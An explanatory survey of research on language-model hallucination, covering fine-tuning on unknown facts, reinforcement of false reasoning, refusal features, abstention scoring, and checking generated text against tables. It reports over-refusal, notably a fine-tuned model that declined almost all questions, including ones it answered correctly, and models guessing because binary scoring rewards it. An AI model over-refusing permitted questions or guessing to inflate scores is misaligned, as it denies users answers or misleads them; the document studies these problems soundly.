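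| Instruments | Drums |

The reference gives his name and dates and then calls him "a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm". The band is not in the table. Training on this pair makes a band name more likely after "a drummer in the", and many similar pairs teach the model to name a band in a musician's biography. When a new table lists no band, the model may supply one anyway.

Dhingra and colleagues found that 62% of WikiBio references contained information missing from the table. This figure describes the references, not how often trained models invented facts. *Sticking to the Facts* (2019) reports less mismatch in WebNLG, whose references were written by people from the data. But human writers also add information. One reference cited by *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (2024) says that a restaurant "is reasonably priced", although the data does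 not mention this. *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* (2024) suggests that such additions are hard to eliminate because data is compact and specific, while prose tends to be more general.

Summarisation has the same problem. For each reference summary of a hospital stay, *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) measured the share of entities that the available notes did not mention. The notes covered only intensive care, but the share of unsupported entities did not rise with the number of days a patient spent elsewhere. Fewer than 2,000 references had no unsupported entities, so the paper dealt with individual sentences instead of discarding whole references.

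Flawed references also distort evaluation. BLEU, a common measure of word overlap with the reference, gave 0.79 to an output that wrongly placed Dahlquist in the Grateful Dead and 0.73 to one that correctly described him as a drummer from Seattle. Dhingra and colleagues therefore proposed PARENT, which also gives credit for content that the table supports and does not penalise a system for leaving out unsupported parts of the reference. PARENT gave the wrong output 0.76 and the correct one 0.84.

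They also asked people to compare texts and to count any information that was not in the table against a text, even if it was true. The best type of system scored 0.40 on the preference scale, while the references scored 0.20. Imitating the references perfectly would therefore have made that system worse by this standard. But the standard does not suit every task. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* points out that a chatbot can make a conversation more engaging by adding a relevant fact from outside the source.

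### Teaching a model facts it did not know

The training examples for a chatbot that answers from memory can contain facts that the model does not know, even though there is no table for the examples to contradict. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how fine-tuning on such examples affects a model.

They first tested which questions the model, a mid-sized version of Google's PaLM 2, could already answer. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collected one greedy answer and 16 random samples for each set. A question was "highly known" if every greedy answer was correct, "maybe known" if only some were, and "weakly known" if only random samples were ever correct. It was "unknown" if all 170 answers were wrong, which was the case for 36% of the questions.

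They then fine-tuned the model on questions from one category at a time and tested it on different questions. The table shows its accuracy at the best stopping point, usually after five to ten passes, and after 50 passes.

| Fine-tuning questions | All test questions, best point | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known test questions, best point | Highly known test questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
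| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 training passes over unknown facts, the model got more than four in ten of the highly known test questions wrong. Most of the loss of accuracy came late in training, because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. The best training questions were those the model could already answer some of the time.

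Gekhman and colleagues also trained on mixtures of known and unknown questions and fitted a line to the results:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*,

where *K* and *U* are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole fine-tuning set. If half of the set is unknown, learning all of that half should cost about 8.3 × 0.5 = 4.2 percentage points. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best point to 38.8% after 50 passes, which is also 4.2 points.

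Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, as did removing the unknown questions. A third option was to replace the answers to those questions with "I don't know". When training stopped at the best point, this reduced wrong answers from 57 to about 22 per 100 test questions, but it also reduced correct answers from 43 to about 36.

The experiment used a single model and short answers. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated it with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of up to 8 billion parameters and confirmed the effect. They trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested other facts that the model had known well beforehand. These are the results for the smallest model:

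| Training | New facts learned | Other known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, known facts only | not applicable | 95.8% |

Feed-forward layers, unlike attention layers, process each token separately and seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge. Updating only the attention layers taught the model the question-and-answer format but almost no new facts, and the model forgot little. This suits a developer who wants to change a model's style but not its knowledge.

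For developers who do want to add facts, Kaplan and colleagues tested self-distillation. They trained the model for one pass on known facts, saved a frozen copy, and continued training on all the facts with an extra penalty:

loss = next-token loss + λ × difference between the new model's probabilities and the frozen copy's.

With λ = 1, the model learned almost as many new facts as in ordinary fine-tuning, but its accuracy on the other known facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15. With 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, the method limited the fall to 1.7 points instead of 7.4.

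The newer study also changes the likely explanation, because it found that the harm depends on the names in the new facts. Gekhman and colleagues had found that unknown facts of one type, such as where a place is, also increased errors on other types, such as who founded a company. They took this as a sign that the model was learning to give answers without any basis in its knowledge. If that were the main cause, any unknown fact should do harm, whatever name it contains. Kaplan and colleagues therefore taught models invented facts about two kinds of names. Facts about realistic names, such as a fictional place called "Bergadena", caused forgetting that grew sharply with the number of facts. Facts about random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb42", caused almost no forgetting, even with a million of them.

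This result also counts against the idea that new facts push out old ones because the model runs out of space. Interference between similar names is the better explanation. For instance, after learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. The experiment somewhat supports the comparison with associative memory that Niimi used to explain blended references, although it concerns fine-tuning and not how pretraining stores such records.

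Interference may also explain the spread to other types of question, since similar names occur in all of them. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes related work in which answers from newly learned facts became more likely even in unrelated contexts.

### Rewarding the answer but not the reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on text it has written, including its mistakes. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the usual reward depends only on the final answer. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) found that this reward also reinforces false statements in the reasoning.

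In one example, the correct answer to a question is Mount Everest. The model's reasoning first states that the mountain is in Arizona and is 3,000 metres high, then retracts both statements and reaches the correct answer. Because the reward applies to the whole response, training also makes the false statements more likely.

The training method, GRPO, generates several responses to each question, eight in this study, and compares their rewards:

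advantage = (reward for this response − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training then makes every token in a response with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If only one of the eight responses is correct, its advantage is about 2.6, while if seven are correct, each has an advantage of about 0.4. Training therefore reinforces a false statement in a lone correct response about seven times as strongly as one in a response that is among seven correct ones. This may be why the models learned false statements most strongly from difficult questions.

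Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on two sets of 3,609 questions. One set came from TriviaQA and the other from QuALITY, a collection of questions about 265 books and articles. They first gave all six models extra pretraining on those texts. For each question with both correct and incorrect responses, they chose a correct response at random and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to look for a false statement in the response's reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini checked statements against the original story or the web and turned each false one into a multiple-choice question. For the Everest example, the question would be where the mountain is, and choosing Arizona would count as recalling the false statement.

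Their memorisation score for a false statement *h* is

*m*(*h*) = average recall of *h* after training on it − recall of *h* just before.

Recall is 1 if the model chooses the false statement and 0 otherwise, and the average covers the versions of the model saved later in training. If a model did not choose Arizona beforehand but chose it in three of four later versions, the score would be 0.75. For Qwen3-4B on QuALITY, recall across all the statements rose from 69.83% to 75.68%, so the score was 5.85 points.

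The table gives the average scores for the six models. The last row averages the published scores for false statements from responses with a wrong final answer.

| Source of the false statements | QuALITY | TriviaQA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded responses | 5.66 | 4.01 | 4.83 |
| Questions not used in training | 0.47 | −0.13 | 0.17 |
| Responses with a wrong final answer | −0.17 | −1.98 | −1.08 |

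Only statements in rewarded responses showed a clear rise in recall, which suggests that the reward caused it. The rise occurred in all six models and lasted through a second pass over the questions. It was about as large with PPO, another common training method. A penalty for moving too far from the original model reduced it by only 0.52 points.

On TriviaQA, the average score was almost the same for statements that the model retracted (3.8 points) as for those it left uncorrected (3.9). A manual check found that 9% to 13% of the retraction labels were wrong, which could hide a small difference but probably not a large one.

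Atmakuru and Goyal then replaced one of the wrong options with "None of the above". After training on a false statement, the models chose this option 7.23 percentage points less often on average, while the rate for questions not used in training changed by only 0.07 points. Atmakuru and Goyal treat this option as a form of abstention, although rejecting the listed answers is not quite the same as saying "I don't know".

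A model may pick a false statement in a multiple-choice question but never produce it in an open answer, so the 4.83 points do not measure an increase in the hallucination rate that users would see. None of the QuALITY questions that the authors checked had a true option, which helps explain why recall was already so high before training. On TriviaQA, 39 of 200 sampled questions had a true option. For those 39, correct choices fell from 27 to 15 during training, and false ones rose from 8 to 14. This is stronger evidence of harm, but the sample is small.

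Other checks support the main result. Changing the order of the options altered scores by only 0.13 points on average, and the false statements also became more probable when the models received the original question without any options.

Training still improved accuracy on new questions, by about 9 points for QuALITY and 3 for TriviaQA over two passes. But between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the rewarded reasoning contained a false statement, so training also repeatedly reinforced errors. Checking every sentence would take a lot of resources, and penalising statements that the model later retracts might discourage the exploration that helps it solve mathematical problems.

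### When a familiar name switches off a refusal

Training also shapes how a model responds to names it does not recognise. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for internal signals of familiarity in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often work out what a feature represents from the text that activates it.

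The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men" activated a known-name feature, while "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activated an unknown-name feature.

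Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect behaviour by changing their strength. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smallest Gemma 2 model, it refused almost every question about unknown names, as well as one about a famous player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, it invented details about a player who does not exist. The unknown-name feature also reduced the model's attention to the name, which it needs to retrieve facts. The effects on refusal were weaker in the larger models.

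Researchers at Anthropic found a similar mechanism in its Claude 3.5 Haiku model in 2025. In a chat, features that lead to a refusal are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers "Basketball" when a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, but it declines to answer for Michael Batkin, an unknown name. Without the chat format, the model continued a sentence about Batkin with "Pickleball".

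A half-familiar name can stop a model from refusing a question even when it does not know the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Its features for familiar names were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The model seems to have treated recognising the name as a sign that it could name a paper. Similarly, Fan and colleagues found that models tended to guess about real but obscure works.

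This account is incomplete. The Anthropic experiments covered a few prompts and often had to change features by much more than their normal activity. Strengthening the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. In Ferrando and colleagues' study, a separate feature linked to uncertainty distinguished right from wrong answers only moderately well, with an AUC of 0.73, where guessing would give 0.5.

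### Structure in meaningless input

A model can also show internal signs of meaning when its input has none. In *From Noise to Narrative* (NeurIPS 2025), Suresh, Joseph and colleagues fed 1.3 million images of random noise to an image-recognition model and trained sparse autoencoders on its internal activity. Many of the resulting features matched consistent categories of real photographs. Some could also change how the model labelled an unrelated picture.

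The result was similar for text. When Suresh and colleagues shuffled the words of passages given to a small language model, one of the model's middle layers activated an average of 81 more features than it did for the normal text.

They then had Google's Gemma 2B summarise 1,006 articles and used another model to score each summary for hallucination, from 0 (none) to 1. The features that each article activated predicted, with 73% accuracy, whether its summary would score above or below the median, but explained only 27% of the variation in scores. Suppressing ten of the 16,384 features in one layer reduced the average score of the worst quarter of summaries from 0.91 to 0.72. The articles were ordinary text, so this part of the study does not show that confusing input caused the hallucinations.

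The evidence does not yet show that the method is ready for deployment, although Mila, the research institute where the authors work, describes it that way in *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*. The paper itself leaves open whether the findings apply to models with tens of billions of parameters, and a score of 0.72 still indicates a lot of hallucination.

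## Getting a model to say it does not know

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, guessing never lowers the score. Even a blind guess at a stranger's birthday will occasionally earn a point. Most published tests are scored this way. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out that the usual reward in reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers works the same way.

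Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

The newer model is slightly less accurate than o4-mini. But if each wrong answer loses *L* points, o4-mini scores 24 − 75*L* per 100 questions and the newer model scores 22 − 26*L*, so the newer model scores higher when *L* exceeds about 0.04. When *L* is 1, the scores are −51 and −4, both below the zero that a program would score by declining every question.

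### The threshold rule

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

*p* − *L* × (1 − *p*),

which is above zero only when

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

The last column shows what an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns on average.

| Penalty *L* | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score at 80% |
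|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer under the first three penalties and abstain under the last. The penalty for a chosen threshold *t* is *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). Thresholds and penalties are easy to mismatch. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues pairs a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2 instead of the correct 3.

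Knowing when to decline requires calibration, which is different from wide knowledge. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a small model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

### Stating the scoring in the question

An open rubric is a test question that states how errors and abstentions will be scored. Kalai and colleagues want models to abstain whenever their confidence is below the target stated in the question, and to adjust as that target changes. They also want the main accuracy tests scored this way, because a few separate hallucination tests have little influence beside hundreds that reward guessing.

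A rubric can also encourage guessing. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* tells models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. This is in effect an open rubric with *L* = 0, which suits a test of how much a model knows.

In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tried open rubrics on four frontier models, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They also tested a simple remedy for guessing, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. These are the scores for GPT-5:

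| Scoring | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy, no rubric | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Open rubric, no penalty | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Open rubric, penalty of 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The remedy looks harmful in the first row and helpful in the last because plain accuracy ignores the errors it prevents. If the remedy turns *c* correct answers and *w* wrong ones into abstentions, the score changes by

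*L* × *w* − *c*.

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the change is −*c*, so the remedy cannot raise the score however many errors it prevents. With a penalty of 1, it raises the score if it prevents more wrong answers than correct ones. In the first row, it prevented 7 correct answers per 100 questions. If it prevented as many in the last row, the gain of 12 points implies that it prevented 19 wrong answers. The prompts differed between the rows, so 19 is only an illustration.

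In the middle row, every lost correct answer would still lower the score. The score rose slightly, so the remedy cannot have made the model withhold many correct answers there, presumably because the prompt made clear that wrong guesses carried no penalty.

According to Moon, all four models abstained more often as the stated threshold and its penalty rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they all scored below a program that always abstains.

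Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users seldom state a threshold. An open rubric can therefore show whether a model adjusts its caution when given a threshold, but not how cautious it will be when the user gives none. The developer still has to choose a default for ordinary use.

### Do models follow the threshold?

A model that abstains often under an open rubric may not be applying the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions. Some prompts stated only the rule, while others also told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average abstention rate.

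| Stated threshold | Rule only | With the added line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

The added line had a very large effect, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had almost none. When given only the rule, some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which a model with fixed beliefs that followed the rule would never do. One version did something like this on 40% of the questions.

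Poor self-knowledge does not fully explain the result. In another test, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct and asked whether to give that answer. The models' choices still barely depended on the threshold. When the prompt included the added line, the abstention rates of eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, changed by less than five percentage points between thresholds of 50% and 90%.

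The frontier models in the *Nature* study did respond to the threshold, so these results may not apply to the strongest systems. But *Honesty over Accuracy* reports that the frontier models it tested typically abstained less than 1% of the time and had error rates above 10%, even with penalties as high as 100. At that penalty, a model that answers every question and gets 90% right would score an average of 0.9 − 100 × 0.1 = −9.1 per question.

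A more dependable approach is to estimate the model's confidence separately and let ordinary software apply the threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) asked models to state their confidence under different penalties. As Moon summarises the results, the models hardly changed how often they abstained when the penalty changed, but applying a threshold to their stated confidence afterwards improved the score. This approach still needs a good measure of confidence.

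### Agreement between answers

One way to measure confidence is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The two-answer remedy is the cheapest version, since it needs only one extra answer. Suppose that a model, asked when a bridge opened, says 1931 60% of the time, 1932 30% of the time and 1930 10% of the time. Two independent answers agree with a probability of

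0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46%.

If 1931 is correct, 36 of those 46 percentage points are correct answers, so accuracy among the answers given rises from 60% to 78%. However, the model then gives the correct answer 36% of the time instead of 60%. If 1932 is correct, accuracy among the answers given falls from 30% to 20%, because agreement favours the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right.

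Comparing dates is easy, but longer answers can express the same idea in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a measure that compares meanings:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, using random sampling.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model makes this judgment.
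3. Work out the share of the probability that belongs to each group. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, use the share of the ten answers.
4. Calculate the entropy of the groups, SE = −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each group's share.

If the ten answers about the bridge split six, three and one, then

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90.

The entropy is 0 when ten answers all have the same meaning, and ln 10, or about 2.30, when each has a different meaning. A measure based on exact wording could also give 2.30 for ten differently phrased answers that all mean 1931. The developer chooses a cut-off, and the system abstains or searches for documents when the entropy is above it.

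Farquhar and colleagues tested how well entropy based on meaning predicted wrong answers from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on trivia, biology, general knowledge and simple mathematics. The average AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on wording. A perfect score is 1, so any cut-off will miss some errors and block some correct answers.

The grouping can also go wrong. When a model gave both "1998" and "1 October 1998" as the launch date of a television service, the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as doubtful.

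Most of the extra computation goes into generating the ten extra answers. If all ten differ, grouping them also takes up to 90 checks of whether one answer implies another. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reports a statistical method that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance. Long texts take more computation because each claim needs its own questions. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and collected three new answers to each question.

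### Errors that the model repeats

Semantic entropy detects what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. It does not detect an error the model makes every time, such as a common misconception learned from its training data.

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) describes a model that was asked "What is a third divided by a half?" The model divided 3 by 0.5 and answered 6. The correct answer is two-thirds, but the sampled answers contained the same mistake, so the semantic entropy was 0.

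Such errors are common enough to matter. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's hallucinations on one set of questions were identical in all ten samples. *Semantic Energy* (2025) found that when all five samples had the same meaning, the answer was wrong nearly half the time in some datasets. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of all hallucinations and the second is a share of the answers that a consistency check would accept. Both may count some correct answers as errors, since some apparent cases turn out to be mistakes in the answer key or by the automatic judge.

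Taking more samples at a lower temperature does not help, because the lower temperature makes the answers more alike. In tests of Mistral models, *HACK* (2025) found even more seemingly certain hallucinations at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

### Probes and self-assessment

A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a model's answer is correct from the model's internal activity. It needs no extra samples, so it takes little compute to run, and in principle it can be trained to detect errors that the model repeats. But it requires access to the model's internal activity and questions with known answers for training.

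Probes often work less well on new kinds of questions. Farquhar and colleagues trained one on the model's final internal state, and its average AUC was 0.69, against 0.79 for semantic entropy. Its performance fell further when the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions. This is a serious weakness because a deployed system will receive questions its developer did not expect.

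A developer can also show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. The probability the model assigns to "True" is a confidence score. The developer uses questions with known answers to convert this score into a realistic probability that the answer is correct. Moon applied a threshold to this confidence score for the 12 small models.

| Threshold | Questions answered | Accuracy of those answers |
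|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% |

Unlike the models' own decisions, this method responds to the threshold, but it also depends on how the scores are converted. Moon converted the scores in the table using answers to the same test questions. When the conversion was based on TriviaQA and the method was tested on another dataset, PopQA, it answered too many questions at a threshold of 75% and scored lower than always abstaining would have.

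### Training a model to abstain

The most direct remedy is to penalize errors in the training reward. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, and uses GRPO, which compares several responses to the same question. Suppose that six of eight responses are wrong and two are abstentions. Under an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, all eight receive 0 and the model learns nothing. With the penalty, the average reward is −0.75. The abstentions then have an advantage of about 1.7 and the errors about −0.6, so training makes abstention more likely.

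*TIAR* (2026) points out that rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error make abstention worthwhile only when the chance of being right is below 50%. *Honesty over Accuracy* lets the developer change this threshold by choosing the penalty for errors. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the penalty at 1 and varies the reward *r* for abstaining, which puts the threshold at (1 + *r*)/2. Setting *r* to 0.5, for example, gives a threshold of 75%.

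The same calculation shows how training can go wrong. Early on, many groups of responses contain only errors and abstentions, so the model may learn to abstain before it learns to answer. Once all the responses to a question are abstentions, they earn the same reward and learning stops. *KARL* (2026) calls this the "abstention trap" and reports that it can reduce accuracy. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives such failures mathematically. Its fix resembles an existing method that rewards the model for answering correctly and reporting its confidence accurately.

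The opposite problem occurs if none of the responses is an abstention. Under the reward used in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026), the threshold then lowers every reward by the same amount, so it does not affect the comparison.

Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, with four variants of reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained a separate selector to decide which of the unchanged model's answers to show. The selector learned from 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions. The table gives results per 100 new TriviaQA questions, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85% and calculated from the published coverage and error rates.

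| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 45.3 | 34.1 | 20.6 |
| Highest-scoring reinforcement-learning variant | 21.5 | 6.1 | 72.4 |
| Filter using the model's own "True" score | 15.6 | 4.6 | 79.8 |
| Trained selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 69.1 |

All three remedies prevented most of the errors but also lost many correct answers. Compared with stating the threshold in the prompt, the selector gave about 30 fewer wrong answers and 19 fewer correct ones. This is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.64 points (19/30). The thresholds in the test correspond to higher penalties, about 1.9 and 5.7 points.

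The selector also took less time to train. Its three runs took 1.9 hours in total, while the 12 reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7. The effects of the reinforcement-learning variants differed so much from run to run that Terven and colleagues could not tell which training choices helped. In an earlier experiment, however, penalising errors clearly helped. On a scale where always abstaining scores 0, Qwen3-14B scored 0.034 on TriviaQA after training with a penalty and about −0.133 after training with a right-or-wrong reward.

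None of these methods worked well on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. The selector gave about 5.4 correct and 4.1 wrong answers per 100 questions, which is worse than always abstaining at these thresholds. Mistakes in automatic grading can also teach a model or selector to withhold correct answers. A person who reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT found that the grader had marked 40 correct ones as wrong. The sample deliberately covered different kinds of cases, so it does not give an overall error rate.

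Moon's training experiment shows how severe over-refusal can become. Moon fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to answer or abstain according to stated thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at 75%. The model answered only 1% of the questions. It declined about 94% of those that the original model had answered correctly and whose estimated chance of being right was above 75%. The caution was also fragile, since the model answered more than 90% of the questions when the prompt included "Keep your reply to a few words".

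The same training worked better on Qwen 2.5 7B, which scored higher at 75% than it would have by always abstaining, so the training does not fail on every model. A developer who knows the penalty for an error in advance may do better to train for that penalty alone. According to Moon, *Honesty over Accuracy* found that a single model trained on several penalties responded only weakly to them, while models each trained on one penalty did better at high penalties than a threshold applied from outside the model.

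## Generating from supplied data and documents

A model that abstains avoids an error but leaves the user without an answer. Grounding gives the model the facts and requires it to base its text on them. In data-to-text generation, the facts come from a table or database. In retrieval, a search system finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Grounding also makes the text easier to check, because the checker can compare it with a known source.

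### From a table to a paragraph

Suppose a program has to report this invented basketball game:

| | Northfield | Harbour City |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 45 | 52 |
| Second half | 53 | 39 |
| Final score | 98 | 91 |
| Top scorer | Petrie, 27 points | Lund, 24 points |

With a current language model, the work has four steps:

1. Select the records worth reporting.
2. Write them in a form the model can read, such as "Northfield | final score | 98".
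3. Put them in a prompt with instructions, and have the model write the text.
4. Check the text against the records.

Real tables are much larger. *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) introduced RotoWire, a collection of basketball statistics paired with professionally written game summaries. The paper's example game has 628 records, and its summary mentions only a few of them.

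The instructions usually forbid additions. For instance, the prompt in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tells the model to use all the given facts and no others, infer nothing and keep every number unchanged. Such instructions probably help. *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs* (2023) suggests that a similar one may be why ChatGPT did not keep generating text beyond its data, as models in another study had. But ChatGPT still inserted unsupported information at a rate of about 10–15%. In 2024, Kasner and Dušek found at least one semantic error in most of the texts that open models wrote from data.

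A model given the Northfield table might write:

> Northfield beat Harbour City 98–81. Northfield led at half-time, and Lund was their top scorer with 27 points. It was their third win in a row.

This reads well but contains four errors:

| Words | Type of error | Comparison with the table |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | Wrong number | Harbour City scored 91 |
| Lund | Wrong name | Petrie scored 27 for Northfield |
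| led | Wrong word | Northfield trailed 45–52 |
| third win in a row | Unsupported addition | The table has no earlier games |

### Copy mechanisms

Older neural systems had particular trouble with names and figures that were rare in their training data. Researchers therefore added a copy mechanism, which lets the network take a word directly from the input. At each step, the network mixes two sets of probabilities:

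P(*w*) = *g* × P_vocabulary(*w*) + (1 − *g*) × P_copy(*w*),

where *g* is the weight the network gives to its own vocabulary at that step. Suppose the text so far is "Petrie scored" and *g* is 0.2. If "27" has a probability of 2% in the vocabulary and 90% among the words to copy, its total probability is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.90, or about 72%.

A network with a copy mechanism scored 0.40 on the preference scale that Dhingra and colleagues used for biographies, and one without it scored −0.12. Some versions of the copying network also used a wider beam search, so copying may not explain the whole gap. A copy mechanism can also pick the wrong cell. In the example, the name "Lund" is copied accurately from the table but attached to the wrong team.

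Current language models usually have no separate copy mechanism, but their attention layers can copy names and numbers from the prompt in much the same way.

### Marking each error by hand

The most dependable check is to have several careful readers mark every error. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, asked three people to mark, label and correct the errors in each text, and took the majority view. The labels were wrong number, wrong name, wrong word, context error, not checkable and other. A context error misleads the reader because of the text around it, as in the sentence about Isaiah Thomas described earlier.

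The markers need rules for unclear cases. A marker could correct "Lund was their top scorer with 27 points" by changing the name to Petrie, or by keeping Lund and changing both the team and the number. Thomson and Reiter ask for the correction with the fewest changes, which here means changing the name.

Thomson and Reiter also count a statement as an error only if it is false in the real world. A marker would therefore look up Northfield's earlier results before judging "third win in a row". Under a strict test of faithfulness, the statement would be an error even if it were true, because the table does not support it. They think their standard is closer to what users want.

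They applied the method to 21 basketball stories from three neural systems, including the one that Wiseman and colleagues built. The markers found 418 errors, or about 20 per story. The stories averaged 289 words, so an error occurred roughly every 15 words.

| Type of error | Errors found | All three markers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 184 | 67% |
| Wrong name | 105 | 71% |
| Wrong word | 80 | 36% |
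| Context error | 19 | 37% |

The other 30 errors were rarer types or cases where no label won a majority. Wrong words were harder to spot than wrong numbers. For 27 of the 80 wrong words, one of the three markers saw no error, and Thomson and Reiter judged that in most such disagreements the marker had missed it. A single proofreader would therefore miss many errors like "led".

Thomson and Reiter estimate that a published sports story should have fewer than one error, and preferably 0.1 on average. For medical reports that support clinical decisions, they suggest fewer than 0.001 per report. Marking the errors in a 300-word story cost about $30 in payments and fees plus half an hour of a researcher's time, which is affordable for testing a system but not for checking everything it writes.

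### Automatic checks

A cheaper check extracts facts from the text and looks them up in the table. From the Northfield paragraph, it might extract "Lund, 27 points" and find that Lund scored 24. Wiseman and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind, and later systems scored above 90% on it. But when Thomson and Reiter compared it with the errors marked by their human annotators, it found only 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names. It cannot detect other types of error, so it found only about a quarter of all errors.

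The measure fails when the text and the data express a fact differently. One story gave a half-time score of 64–52, but the data listed points by quarter, so the program had no matching record to check it against. The program also handled "double-double" poorly. This basketball term means reaching ten or more in two categories, such as points and rebounds, and the systems almost always used it incorrectly.

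PARENT, the measure by Dhingra and colleagues, compares the text's n-grams with both the table and a reference text. Leaving aside an adjustment for repeated n-grams, the credit for each one is

credit(*g*) = 1 if *g* is in the reference, and *w*(*g*) if not,

where *w*(*g*) is the share of its words that appear in the table. Precision is the average credit, combined over lengths of one to four words. Recall measures how much of the reference and the table the text covers:

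recall = (coverage of the reference)^(1−λ) × (coverage of the table)^λ.

A higher λ gives the table more weight. Reference n-grams that the table does not support count for less. The final score is

PARENT = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

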